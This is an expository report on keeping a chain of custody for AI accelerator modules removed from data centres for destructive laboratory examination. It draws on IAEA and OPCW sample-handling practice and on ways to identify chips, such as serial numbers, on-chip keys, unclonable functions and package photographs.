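# Chain of Custody for AI Chips Sent for Destructive Laboratory Examination

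## Why an inspector would remove an AI chip and destroy it

AI chips are processors designed for neural network arithmetic. Companies install thousands of them in data centers to train and run large AI models. Governments that want to supervise this work are interested in the chips because chips are easier to find and count than code or data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, states can restrict who buys advanced chips, and the number of operations performed is a measurable but rough proxy for what a model can do.

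Many proposed rules would require AI chips to, for example, keep a log of their work or stop working outside an agreed location. Whoever enforces such a rule needs to know that the chip in the rack is the one its maker described and that nobody has tampered with it since. Tests on a running chip can verify part of this. Verifying the rest may require taking the chip out, removing its package, stripping the silicon layer by layer and imaging each layer with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip.

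Three parties have a stake in such an examination. The operator is the company or state body that runs the data center and gives up the chip. The inspectorate, which could be an international agency, a foreign government or a domestic regulator, selects chips and has them examined. The laboratory examines the chip, and might belong to the inspectorate, a neutral state or a private firm. None of them has much reason to trust the others, so they need a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held an item, where, when and under what protection. Police keep such records for physical evidence, and arms control inspectors keep them for samples.

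### What comes out of the server

An inspector would normally remove a whole accelerator module from a server, not a bare chip. The module carries an AI chip, its stacked memory and its power circuits. The chip itself is the logic die, a piece of silicon about the size of a large postage stamp that does the arithmetic. On NVIDIA's H100, a widely used data center chip, the die has 80 billion transistors. Several stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit beside the die, each made of thin memory dies bonded together. During training, these stacks hold the model's weights (the numbers the network learns), but usually only some of them, because a large model does not fit in one module. A thin slab of wiring connects the die to the memory, and a substrate underneath supports them all. Together, these parts make up the package. Solder joins the package to a circuit board, which also holds voltage regulators,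 connectors and small auxiliary chips. Layouts differ between products, and some newer packages contain two logic dies.

Firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and controls it, is typically stored in more than one place. Much of it is in a flash memory chip on the board, where an update can replace it. The first instructions to run at power-on are often in read-only memory inside the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, notes that manufacturers often make this code permanent, so no later update can fix a flaw in it. The H100 also holds cryptographic keys that NVIDIA fuses into the silicon during manufacture.

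This matters for custody because someone could tamper with a module at any of these points, and the traces would differ. Rewriting the flash chip leaves the silicon unchanged. A magnifying glass may reveal a component added to the board, but not a connection severed deep in the die. The parts also differ in what information they could reveal, because high-bandwidth memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, while the contents of flash memory and fused keys remain.

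### Three questions for an examination

An inspectorate may want to know whether a chip matches its declared design, whether someone altered this particular unit after manufacture, or whether someone disabled a safeguard on it. These are separate questions, and a chip can pass one test and fail another. If the factory built in a hardware Trojan, a malicious change made to a circuit during design or fabrication, the chip departs from its declared design even though nobody has touched it since it left the factory (unless the declared design includes the Trojan). A module with rewritten firmware may still match its design in every transistor.

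Destruction is hardest to avoid when an inspector needs to match a chip to its design. In the process Baker and colleagues describe, the examiner first checks that the manufactured layout is the claimed one, and then that the claimed circuit corresponds to that layout with nothing added. Chip companies already do similar work when they investigate failures or dispute intellectual property claims. They remove the chip's layers one at a time (delayering), scan each layer, and reconstruct the circuit from the images. If the inspectorate also distrusts the designer, somebody has to study the design itself, because microscopy cannot settle whether a faithfully copied design contains a backdoor.

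Ordinary laboratories cannot at present image a chip's nanometre-scale structures without destroying it. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) reviews the non-destructive options and finds that X-ray tomography has so far either needed a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator, or offered limited resolution, and that infrared imaging also has limited resolution. Destructive imaging does show these structures, but it destroys the specimen and takes many hours of skilled work, so examiners use it only on a small random sample. They then draw a statistical conclusion about the chips still running.

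An inspector may have to destroy a chip to determine whether it was altered after manufacture. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) reports that X-ray and CT scans can reveal physical irregularities and anomalies in the packaging. More conclusive methods open the package and may destroy the part. An inspector can therefore prove tampering without destroying the chip if the tampering was crude enough to show up on a scan. It is harder to show that a chip was not altered, because a clean X-ray image would be weak evidence against the more sophisticated methods. Ansari lists what a state with a good failure-analysis laboratory could do, including editing a circuit with a focused ion beam.

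To check whether a safeguard has been disabled, an inspector would naturally start by switching the chip on and using attestation. The chip signs a statement of its identity and firmware with an embedded key, and the inspector compares the statement with what an unmodified chip would report. Baker and colleagues consider this relatively straightforward if the layers underneath are secure. However, the firmware is involved in attesting to itself, so malicious firmware might produce a false statement. Their remedy is to delayer the chip in a laboratory and scan the memory that stores the firmware, ideally only the small part that holds the first boot code. An inspector who already trusts the hardware can therefore check the safeguard without destroying the chip, though that trust may depend on other chips that a laboratory has taken apart.

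### Shavit's proposal of 2023

The idea of inspecting AI chips for traces of tampering goes back to Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) asked how one government could check that another had not secretly trained a forbidden model. Shavit assumed an adversary that would break the rules only if it could still appear to follow them. In the proposed scheme, the chip's firmware copies the weights in its memory to storage at random moments and keeps a hash of them, a short code that identifies them. Inspectors later collect the hashes from a random sample of chips, and the operator must show which training run produced each hash.

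The scheme depends on the firmware keeping an accurate log. Shavit concedes that hardware security specialists generally accept that a person with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation and its requirement for signed firmware, and an operator has that access. Shavit therefore proposes inspecting chips afterwards, arguing that most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that would be "nearly-impossible to hide", especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. Inspectors need to examine only enough chips to catch one from each large training run, and Shavit gives a formula for the number.

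The inspector first confirms that the chip's serial number is the one requested, which also shows that the owner has not secretly sold it, then reads the log, and finally checks that nobody has physically tampered with the logging mechanism. The inspection can take place in the data center, which saves money if several of the sampled chips are in one building. Alternatively, the chips can be taken to a neutral inspection site. Shavit thinks this is practical because the chips are generally in servers that are easy to remove, and suggests taking out sensitive parts such as storage before the journey. An operator that doesn't want foreign inspectors in its data center might well prefer a neutral site.

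None of the steps Shavit lists requires destroying the chip. The short passage on the neutral site also leaves open who carries the chips there, who watches them on the way, and what happens if the two sides disagree about the findings. In the data center, the operator could at least stand next to the inspector, but custody becomes a separate problem once the chip leaves the building.

### Removal and destruction in later proposals

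Later reports discussed both removal and destruction, but mostly separately. They usually place destruction at or near the factory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that international inspectors confirm that a few randomly selected, newly fabricated chips implement the intended design. A small group of experts from each country might do this under strict information security. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) contains a more detailed plan for "guarantee processors", proposed companion chips that would enforce agreed rules on an AI chip. The overseers would randomly assign these processors to different testing facilities, ship them in tamper-evident packaging, and thoroughly image only some of the sample because imaging is expensive. Baker and colleagues would also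 delayer and scan a random sample, but they describe these steps as technically challenging and list comparing a scanned layout with the declared design as an open research problem.

The closest recent proposal for removing chips does not involve laboratory examination. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, pick chips at random by serial number and ask their owners to send them in. The owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check its identifiers, look for signs of tampering and return it without examining its circuits. The short deadline tests where the chip is, since a chip smuggled to another country would probably not arrive in time.

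The proposal that comes closest to combining removal and destruction is the highest of four levels of assurance that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines for outside audits of AI companies. This level would give "treaty-grade" confirmation and would require a full understanding of the company's computing hardware. According to Ansari, it includes short-notice visits to facilities and destructive tests on samples of hardware, and its proponents call it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Ansari rates ordinary physical inspection as deployable today, so getting an inspector into the building seems less difficult than the steps that would have to follow, such as destructive testing.

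Writers on a future AI treaty tend to assume there will be inspectors but say little about inspectors taking specimens. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty under which inspectors may have to confirm in person that AI hardware stays switched off if other methods give too little assurance. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose a new inspectorate modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which would rely mainly on continuous monitoring with site visits as a backup, but they do not discuss removing chips.

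Inspectors may need to take chips from data centers because sampling at the factory covers only chips made while inspectors were present, and cannot show what an operator did to a chip afterwards. Scher and Thiergart estimate that low millions of high-performance AI chips already existed when they wrote. Factory sampling does look cheaper and less intrusive if, as Ansari argues, the more serious threat is a backdoor inserted at the design, packaging or foundry stage, which spreads across a whole production run. Ansari points out that even a capable state could not plausibly edit thousands of chips one at a time. Baker and colleagues observe that heavy hardware checks matter most where the inspected side operates the equipment and an untrusted supplier made it, and that an inspectorate could rely more on its own devices, such as taps on the network between chips. Destructive examination would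 then be a fallback for cases of suspicion, probably its most realistic use.

No inspectorate today takes AI chips out of data centers and destroys them under rules that both sides have accepted. The diplomacy of late 2026 shows no sign of such a regime. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the White House accord of September as a one-page pact of industry self-regulation and mentions no hardware inspection. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports only a dialogue and a channel for incidents from the US–China talks.

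### What the chain of custody has to establish

The AI literature often uses "chain of custody" broadly, for a chip's paper trail through the supply chain. Avellar and Grunewald, for example, use it for the contracts, shipping manifests and intake records that follow a chip from manufacturer to final facility. Here it means only the record that starts when an inspector selects a module in a rack. That record has to establish four things. No treaty yet sets them out for chips, but they follow from what each side could lose.

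The chain of custody must show that the laboratory has the right chip. An operator with something to hide could hand over a clean one instead, and Avellar and Grunewald warn that owners could move the identifier from one chip to another or submit a replica. They cite as an example a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men illegally sent servers to China and set out non-working replicas for inspectors, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers.

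The chip must also be in the same state as when it left the rack. The inspectorate will worry that someone restored the original firmware on the way to the laboratory, while the operator will worry that someone planted the evidence or that an examiner will mistake a crack from rough handling for the mark of a probe.

No secrets should leak on the journey. Removing the storage drives, as Shavit suggests, protects most of the operator's data, but the module still contains firmware, keys and perhaps logs. Delayering also exposes the chip's design, which usually belongs to a company other than the operator or the inspectorate. Baker and colleagues accept that strong hardware checks may require significant disclosures of this kind, but add that the loss may be smaller than it looks because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the design of leading chips.

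Finally, the examination must produce a result that neither side can invent or deny. This is harder than when the object stays intact, because the examination destroys the evidence. A dishonest laboratory could report a Trojan that was never there, and the operator could not ask for the chip back to prove otherwise. An operator caught with a real Trojan could blame the laboratory, and the inspectorate would have only images, witnesses and any other chips it had kept under seal as evidence.

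## How the IAEA and the OPCW handle samples

Two international inspectorates already send samples from inspected sites to laboratories in other countries, and their procedures are the obvious starting point for chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both mostly handle substances such as dust, powder, soil, solvent and blood. A technician can divide most of these and expect much the same result from each portion. This is not possible with an accelerator module, so only some of the procedures would transfer to chips.

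### A swipe sample, from clean room to laboratory

IAEA inspectors collect two kinds of sample. Nuclear material samples are small amounts of declared uranium or plutonium, which the IAEA uses to check a state's accounts of its nuclear material. Environmental samples are dust that inspectors wipe from surfaces with cotton cloths, and they can reveal undeclared activities. The IAEA's *Swipe Check* (2017) traces the method to Iraq in the 1990s. Inspectors could not take conventional samples from a bombed nuclear facility, so they wiped its remains with cotton towels and found uranium ranging from depleted to highly enriched.

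The IAEA's instruments can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium, so dust from an inspector's previous visit could lead to a false accusation. Laboratory staff therefore pack the sampling kits in a clean room in Seibersdorf, Austria. A kit contains two pairs of latex gloves, zip-lock bags and six to ten cotton swipes. The inspector opens the sealed swipes only at the place to be sampled. *Life cycle of a sample* (Wagman, 2022) describes a kit that also includes "pre-inspection check samples", presumably to show whether the inspector or the kit was already contaminated.

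After wiping a surface, the inspector puts each cloth in its own plastic bag, then puts all the bags and the paperwork in a larger one. The outer bag stays sealed until it reaches the IAEA. According to Wagman, either somebody delivers it to the laboratory by hand or the Agency ships it by a secure transport process.

At Seibersdorf, staff screen the samples for radioactivity and for their main elements, and replace identifying details with a code that hides the country and place of collection. They then distribute the samples between the IAEA's laboratory and a network of laboratories in member states, mixing in quality-control samples without telling the laboratories which these are. According to the IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear* (2021), one laboratory always examines individual particles, and another often analyses the whole sample in parallel.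 The laboratories report their measurements, and IAEA staff compare these with the state's declaration.

The code makes it harder for a laboratory to favour an ally or frame a rival, as long as the Agency keeps the key secret and the sample does not reveal where it came from. A chip's origin would be harder to hide. The inspectorate could cover the printed serial number, but the module may also have an electronic identifier, and a model sold in only a few countries would narrow down where the chip came from.

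In 2023, the IAEA collected 600 environmental samples and 565 nuclear material samples. *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* (Balsley, Humphrey and Baude, 2024) reports that the annual number of environmental samples had doubled in a decade, from about 300. The Agency's own laboratory can analyse at most 20% of them, and other laboratories in the network analyse the rest. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the network had 26 qualified laboratories in 13 countries and the European Commission. The United States, Russia and China each have at least one, which helps when one of them dislikes a result.

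The network has not kept up with demand. Balsley and colleagues found that an average environmental sample took a month longer to process than in 2019, and they estimated that qualifying a new laboratory takes two to five years. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) still lists more capacity for these samples among the agency's 17 most urgent needs for outside support. An inspectorate for chips would have to qualify its laboratories well before the first dispute, and there are probably few that can delayer an advanced chip.

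### What the standard safeguards agreement gives each side

The IAEA's rights come from agreements with individual states. Most follow a standard text, INFCIRC/153, reprinted in *IAEA Safeguards* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Under it, the state keeps its own accounts of nuclear material and the Agency verifies them, partly through independent measurements.

Under paragraph 75 of INFCIRC/153, IAEA inspectors may watch the operator take samples at the points where it measures material for its accounts, and check that the method produces representative samples. They may also observe how the operator treats and analyses these samples, and obtain duplicates. If that is not enough, they can arrange with the state for additional samples, or have the operator's laboratory analyse the IAEA's own standard samples. Because the inspectors receive a duplicate, the operator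 keeps material of its own to test.

According to a 2011 IAEA handbook, an inspector who takes a nuclear material sample treats it at the plant so that its chemical form will not change on the journey, then packages, seals and ships it. A working paper records the weight or volume and the composition that the operator declared, alongside what the inspector verified. The laboratory aims for at least two results per sample, because the spread between them shows how much error came from dividing and treating the material. For one common uranium test, it asks for at least 50 milligrams, enough for four portions of 10 milligrams or more.

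This scheme is poorly suited to chips. A few grams of well-mixed powder can represent the whole drum, but one module can represent other modules only statistically, and not at all if someone altered that module alone. Weighing is also less useful, because a missing gram of powder is evidence that someone opened the bottle, but rewriting a module's firmware doesn't change its weight.

The agreement's rules on secrets are easier to apply to AI chips. The Agency must take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and may not pass on what it learns to any state, organisation or person. The exception is that it may give specific information to its Board of Governors and to staff who need it for their duties, but only as far as necessary. If a state considers some design information particularly sensitive, it can ask the Agency to examine it on the state's premises. The documents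 then stay there, as long as inspectors can readily see them again. A chip designer might accept similar terms for its layout files, which the examiners would need for comparison with the delayered die.

The agreement offers less protection to a state that disputes a finding. An arbitral tribunal can settle most disagreements, with each side appointing one arbitrator and those two electing a third. But the tribunal cannot rule on the Board's finding that the Agency cannot verify that no material was diverted. Before the Board acts, it must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. A state can do so by opening a storage site or producing the missing material, but an operator whose chip has already been taken apart layer by layer would have much less to offer.

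### One chemical sample in eight portions

At an ordinary chemical plant, plant staff normally collect samples for OPCW inspectors under their own protocols and safety rules, according to *Chemical Analysis in the Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* by Gregg (2014), then head of the OPCW Laboratory. Inspectors collect the samples themselves when they investigate an alleged attack or conduct a challenge inspection, which one state requests because it suspects another.

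An OPCW poster from about 2014 gives the usual sample sizes, including 250 millilitres of water, 250 grams of soil and 10 grams of a bulk solid. The inspection team divides each sample into eight portions. It gives one to the inspected state as a reference, uses two for analysis on site and sets aside five in case an off-site laboratory has to check the result.

The team analyzes samples on site mainly by gas chromatography–mass spectrometry, which separates the compounds in a mixture and records a pattern of masses for each. Software compares the patterns with a database of compounds relevant to the Convention. A team leader who thinks outside analysis is necessary recommends it to the OPCW's Director-General. At least two accredited laboratories then receive portions of the sample.

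Under this scheme, the state can test its own portion if it doubts the official result, and the OPCW can send out another if a laboratory makes a mistake. Both safeguards require the portions to be equivalent. A suspect die can't be divided into equivalent portions for the operator and the laboratories, and a different chip from the same rack might not have the same alteration.

The on-site instruments can also run in a restricted mode to protect trade secrets. Gregg explains that in this mode the software searches only for compounds in the reference database, so the inspectors do not learn what else the plant makes. The OPCW lists this among the limitations of its analysis, since a restricted search may prevent the analyst from fully characterising a sample. A similar restriction would probably be a more serious limitation for chips. An examiner could agree to image only certain regions,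 but a hardware Trojan could be anywhere on the die, and an operator would have an obvious reason to put it in a forbidden region.

### The legal duties

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* contains the binding rules. Representatives of the inspected state or the facility take samples at the team's request and in the inspectors' presence, unless both sides agree in advance that the team may take them. The state may keep portions of every sample or take duplicates. The analysis takes place on site where possible, and the state has the right to be present.

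Before leaving, the inspectors meet the state's representatives and give them their preliminary findings in writing, with a list of the samples and other material they are taking away. The head of the team signs this document, and the state's representative countersigns it only to show that he or she has taken note of the contents. This procedure would work equally well for a module, because an operator could sign for the serial numbers without conceding that the inspectors' suspicions were justified.

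Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW's Director-General has the "primary responsibility" for the security, integrity and preservation of samples sent to outside laboratories, and must protect their confidentiality. The Director-General must establish a strict regime for collecting, handling, transporting and analysing samples, certify the laboratories, oversee their equipment, procedures and quality control, and choose which of them work on each case. At least two laboratories must analyse the samples. The Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff, must account for every sample, and the laboratories return unused material to the Secretariat, not to the inspected state. The final inspection report must describe the laboratories' equipment and methods in detail.

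The rules give the state a right to be present only during on-site analysis, so it depends on its retained portion of the sample if it wants to challenge an outside laboratory's result. For chips, this would be a serious gap because all of the destructive work would happen in an outside laboratory and the operator would have no portion of the examined die. A chip agreement would need to let the operator watch the examination, or at least see the raw images.

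Negotiators took a long time to turn these duties into procedures. The OPCW's *Background Paper on the Conduct of Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) reports that almost six years after the Convention took effect, states had still not agreed the detailed rules for protecting samples sent off site, "despite intense negotiation", and that transport remained difficult. The Secretariat had conducted more than 1,300 inspections by then, but sampling had played a smaller part than expected, partly because of its cost.

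### How a laboratory qualifies

According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, a laboratory must meet an accredited quality standard, usually ISO 17025, and pass regular proficiency tests to receive authentic samples; its government's endorsement is not enough. The tests cover chemical analysis, sample handling, chain of custody and reporting, with separate tests for environmental samples and for biomedical ones such as blood. If a laboratory fails, the OPCW may suspend or withdraw its designation, and it can then no longer receive authentic samples.

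The OPCW does not publish which laboratories worked on which case. This shields the laboratories from pressure, but outsiders have to trust the OPCW's choice. Gregg counted 21 designated laboratories in 17 countries in May 2014, including China, Iran, Russia and the United States, so the OPCW can avoid relying only on laboratories in one political camp.

Proficiency tests would be at least as useful for chips. An inspectorate could give a candidate laboratory a mix of untouched chips and chips with known alterations, then measure how many alterations it finds and how often it reports one in an untouched chip. False positives may matter more than misses. The OPCW considers false positives and process-related impurities the biggest challenge for its own sampling, because a wrong accusation would damage relations between states.

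### The exercise of 2003

In early 2003, while states were still negotiating the detailed procedures, the OPCW Secretariat tested a draft with a dummy case. The OPCW's *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003) describes how a laboratory in Singapore prepared an organic liquid to represent evidence from an inspection. Laboratories in Britain, South Africa and the United States would analyse it.

The exercise leader flew to Singapore and asked the Director-General for permission to send the sample off site. The leader also described the sample's appearance by secure telephone to the OPCW Laboratory in Rijswijk, in the Netherlands. While the sample was on its way, chemists there used the description to prepare two kinds of look-alike. One was a control, a similar liquid to which they had added a known chemical. The other was a blank, a similar liquid they had checked to make sure it contained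 no chemicals listed in the Convention.

The leader split the liquid, sealed the vials and packed them in a transport container. No carrier was available to fly it to the Netherlands, so it went by cargo plane to Luxembourg, where the national authorities helped speed it through customs. It then travelled by road with an OPCW escort. It reached Rijswijk at half past midnight on 30 January and was kept overnight in a secure archive that only two people together could enter. The laboratory also had video cameras and tamper-evident seals on its windows and emergency exits.

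Staff unpacked five vials, checked their seals and weights, and kept two in reserve. They put each of the other three in a new container with one control sample and one blank, so every analysing laboratory received three vials that looked the same. A confidentiality officer and the facilitator of the negotiations on the procedures watched the repacking.

The onward journeys went less smoothly. Bad weather kept the British container and its escort overnight in the port of Harwich. The American container waited three days in Luxembourg because an airport clearance arrived late and the carrier flew to Los Angeles only twice a week. Its escort then had to stop in Washington for entry formalities. Air transport rules also allow an airline or an individual pilot to refuse such cargo. Each delay means that someone has to guard the container for longer.

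All three laboratories identified the chemical in the control sample and reported nothing in the blank. They also found the same listed chemical in the real sample, but one laboratory found a second after concentrating the liquid considerably. This could easily happen with chips, where one laboratory might image at a finer resolution and see something another missed. The two sides would have to agree beforehand how closely the laboratories should look and what counts as a reportable difference.

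According to the OPCW, the laboratories met the 14-day deadline for their reports. In its chronology, however, the British report reached the Director-General 18 days after the handover, so some of the delay may have come from delivering a confidential document. The Secretariat recommended hand delivery of such reports, secrecy agreements with all designated laboratories, and round-the-clock guards at Rijswijk while real samples were there. It also recommended that future proficiency tests use unlabelled vials, like those in the exercise, so that laboratories would practise under the arrangement used in a real case.

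The exercise is good evidence that several states can move a sample across four continents and get consistent results. It is weaker evidence that they would catch cheating, because everybody involved wanted the exercise to succeed and its objectives did not include catching someone who tried to open a container or swap a vial. An inspectorate for chips should probably run a version in which a hostile team tries both.

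### Two investigations in Syria

A nerve agent attack near Damascus on 21 August 2013 tested the procedures in practice. A United Nations mission with OPCW and World Health Organization staff was already in Syria. In Gregg's account, its members interviewed victims and collected samples on 26, 28 and 29 August, and the samples arrived at the OPCW Laboratory late on 30 August. The laboratory sent portions to other laboratories on 2 and 4 September. Four laboratories, two for environmental and two for biomedical samples, returned preliminary results between 8 and 10 September. The mission sent its report to the UN Secretary-General on 13 September, concluding that the attackers had used sarin.

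The team did not follow the eight-portion procedure. It did no chemical analysis in Syria, although staff separated plasma from blood and refrigerated it, and the OPCW Laboratory split the samples only after they arrived. The findings therefore depended on secure custody during the journey to Rijswijk, but the inspectors had taken the samples themselves and could document each transfer. Governments went on arguing about who had launched the attack, a question outside the mission's mandate, but few seriously disputed that sarin had been used.

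The mission's custody records covered only what happened after it arrived. It collected its first samples five days after the attack, and it noted in its report that other people had been at the sites and had moved fragments. Similarly, even a perfect record of a chip's custody from the rack to the laboratory does not show who had access to the rack the week before.

Custody was weaker after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, an opposition-held town in north-western Syria, on 4 April 2017. For security reasons, the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission did not visit the town. Its members attended autopsies in a neighbouring country and obtained biomedical samples from survivors there, but environmental samples from the site came through third parties. In its June 2017 report, the mission acknowledged that it could not establish a complete chain of custody for the environmental samples. It nevertheless concluded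 that people had been exposed to sarin or a similar substance.

In October 2017 the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a body the UN and the OPCW set up to assign responsibility, blamed the Syrian government. Syria and Russia rejected the finding. Russia objected in particular that investigators had not visited the site and had relied on samples without proper custody. That November, Russia ended the Mechanism's mandate with vetoes in the UN Security Council. It had already vetoed one extension before the report appeared, so custody was not the only reason, but the gap in custody let critics reject the finding without having to explain the chemical evidence.

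The investigators responded mainly by citing corroborating evidence. Samples from the site that the Syrian government itself had supplied also contained sarin, which made it harder to argue that opposition sympathisers had doctored the evidence. The Mechanism studied the chemical by-products and concluded that the sarin had most likely been made with a precursor from Syria's original stockpile.

A chip inspectorate could not count on independent evidence to make up for a gap in custody. A chemical agent leaves traces in soil, blood and animals, which different people can collect independently. A Trojan inserted at the factory might likewise turn up in other chips from the same production run. But if somebody altered a single module, that module may be the only evidence, and a gap in its custody would be much harder to repair.

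### What carries over to a chip

Most of the IAEA and OPCW rules on witnesses, transport and laboratories would probably also work for AI chips, but rules that rely on splitting a sample into equivalent portions would need a substitute.

| Feature of IAEA or OPCW practice | Would it carry over to a chip? |
|---|---|
| Both sides watch the sampling and sign a list of what leaves | Yes, with serial numbers and photographs |
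| Sealed packaging, an escort and a record of each transfer | Yes, with packaging that fits a module |
| A code hides the sample's origin | Partly, because the chip may identify itself |
| Laboratories qualify through proficiency tests | Yes, using chips with known alterations |
| Blind controls and blanks accompany the real sample | Yes, but each test destroys another chip |
| The inspected state keeps a portion | No, it assumes a divisible substance |
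| Two laboratories repeat the analysis | No for the same die, though both can study the images |
| Laboratories return unused material | Only for parts they did not destroy |

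## Proving that the chip examined is the chip removed

An accelerator module has a serial number, usually a cryptographic key, and many small manufacturing flaws of its own, which an inspector can check at the rack and again at the laboratory. A vial of solvent has no such features, so the IAEA and the OPCW have to identify a chemical sample by its labelled container. This advantage ends when the laboratory starts taking the chip apart.

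The Nuclear Threat Initiative's overview *Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures* distinguishes a tag, which is any feature that identifies a particular item, from a seal, which records whether someone has gained access to it. An intact seal shows that nobody opened the box after the inspectors closed it, but they may have put the wrong chip inside. A chip with the right serial number may still have been altered, because an operator can cut a connection deep in the die without changing the number.

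Inspectors need to track each chip's identity because they cannot assume that all chips of one model are interchangeable. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, that there is no known way to prove two chips identical.

*Tags* (Fetter and Garwin, 1990), a chapter on verifying limits on tanks and artillery in Europe, describes three ways to defeat an identifying tag, all of which are possible with chips. A cheat can counterfeit the tag, move it to another item (swapping), or reroute signals so that the inspector's reader receives the response of a genuine tag somewhere else (spoofing).

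### Serial numbers and registries

A printed serial number is only the operator's claim about a module's identity. In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that one defendant and a broker in the Super Micro case used a hair dryer to move the stickers onto the replica servers. Some of the same replicas had allegedly already stood in a warehouse for an audit by the manufacturer.

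Many chips also have a serial number burned into the silicon. Heat from a hair dryer cannot change this number, but altered firmware might report a different one. So Shavit lists an unchangeable burned-in number among the priorities for chip designers.

The inspector also needs a list to check the number against. Shavit proposes a chip-owner directory that several governments would maintain. They would count chips at the factories, follow them through dicing and packaging, and link each finished chip's number to its owner. Random inspections would test whether the directory was still accurate. Harack and colleagues call such a list a chip registry. They think a registry with live updates over the internet would most likely need a private key in every chip, while one that relies on occasional physical inspections might need only glitter and photographs.

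Fetter and Garwin calculate how much copyable identifiers weaken inspections. In their example, a country has 20,000 permitted tanks at 50 sites and secretly adds 10% more by repeating the painted numbers. Inspectors who visit two sites a week and check a tenth of the tanks there would need about a year for an even chance of finding two tanks with the same number. With tags that nobody could copy, a visit to one site would have a 98% chance of exposing the violation, because any tank without a genuine tag would be proof on its own. Copied labels on modules would cause the same problem.

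### A private key in the chip

A private key is much harder to copy than a label. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its private key, and the inspector checks the signature using the matching public key. The number is new each time, so a recording of an earlier answer would fail the check.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study, describes how this works on NVIDIA's GPUs. One of the fused keys is a device identity key, and a chain of five certificates connects the GPU to NVIDIA's root certificate. The GPU also combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a separate attestation key. A firmware change should therefore change the attestation key but not the identity key, so checking both gives an inspector evidence of identity and some evidence of integrity.

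A valid signature still doesn't prove that the key is inside the module in front of the inspector. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. A cheat might also steal the key, and Shavit warns of side-channel attacks, which work out a key from physical traces such as a chip's power consumption. A manufacturer could keep copies of the keys it installs, which would matter if the inspectorate suspected the manufacturer of helping the operator.

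Harack and colleagues refer to "serious ongoing questions" about the security of on-chip keys, including those in new NVIDIA GPUs and in traditional security modules. They have similar doubts about physical unclonable functions, though they think these may be more resistant to tampering. They still suggest that a sufficiently protected key might be enough for a registry. The doubts are probably less serious at the rack than over the internet, because an inspector at the rack can disconnect the module from everything else.

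### Random variation as a fingerprint

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose output depends on random manufacturing variation, such as tiny differences in delay between wires that should be identical. The inspector records the chip's responses to a set of challenges, then repeats some of the challenges later to check that the responses match. Even the manufacturer cannot deliberately make a second chip with the same variation. However, an attacker who collects enough responses may learn to predict them, and the responses can drift with temperature and age. A PUF can reveal a substitution only if someone trustworthy recorded its responses before the suspected swap.

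In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) obtained something similar from ordinary GPUs with no special circuit. Their program maps how long each of the chip's processing units takes to reach different parts of memory. They took 358 maps while running an NVIDIA RTX 5090 at full load for six hours. The median jitter was only 0.09 clock cycles, and every map correlated almost perfectly with the first.

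The program also distinguished an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 every time, but these are different products with different numbers of processing units. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that this does not show the method can tell apart two units of the same model, and cite earlier research to support that claim. A chain of custody would depend on this ability, since an operator replacing a suspect module would naturally use another of the same model. Six hours in one machine is also an easier test than a week's journey followed by measurement in a different server.

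### Photographs and glitter

Inspectors who distrust the electronics can photograph the texture of the package instead. Tolk (1992), in *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*, sets out four principles that Don Bauder developed at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Anyone with the same technology can duplicate a pattern made to a specification. Any surface feature can also be duplicated, as can any flat pattern, however complicated. The hardest pattern to copy is a multidimensional one produced by a random process.

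Fetter and Garwin are more optimistic about surfaces, and include the detailed roughness of metal among the patterns that nobody can reproduce. Whether a forger can copy a chip's surface may depend on how much time they have. An operator would have three years to copy the texture if the registry had held a photograph for that long, but only the days of the journey, with the module in a sealed box, if inspectors took the photograph at removal. Tolk accepts a relatively simple tag for items under constant, reliable supervision. A photograph of the package is therefore probably good enough to match the chip in the laboratory to the one removed from the rack, but it would be weak as the only identifier in a registry.

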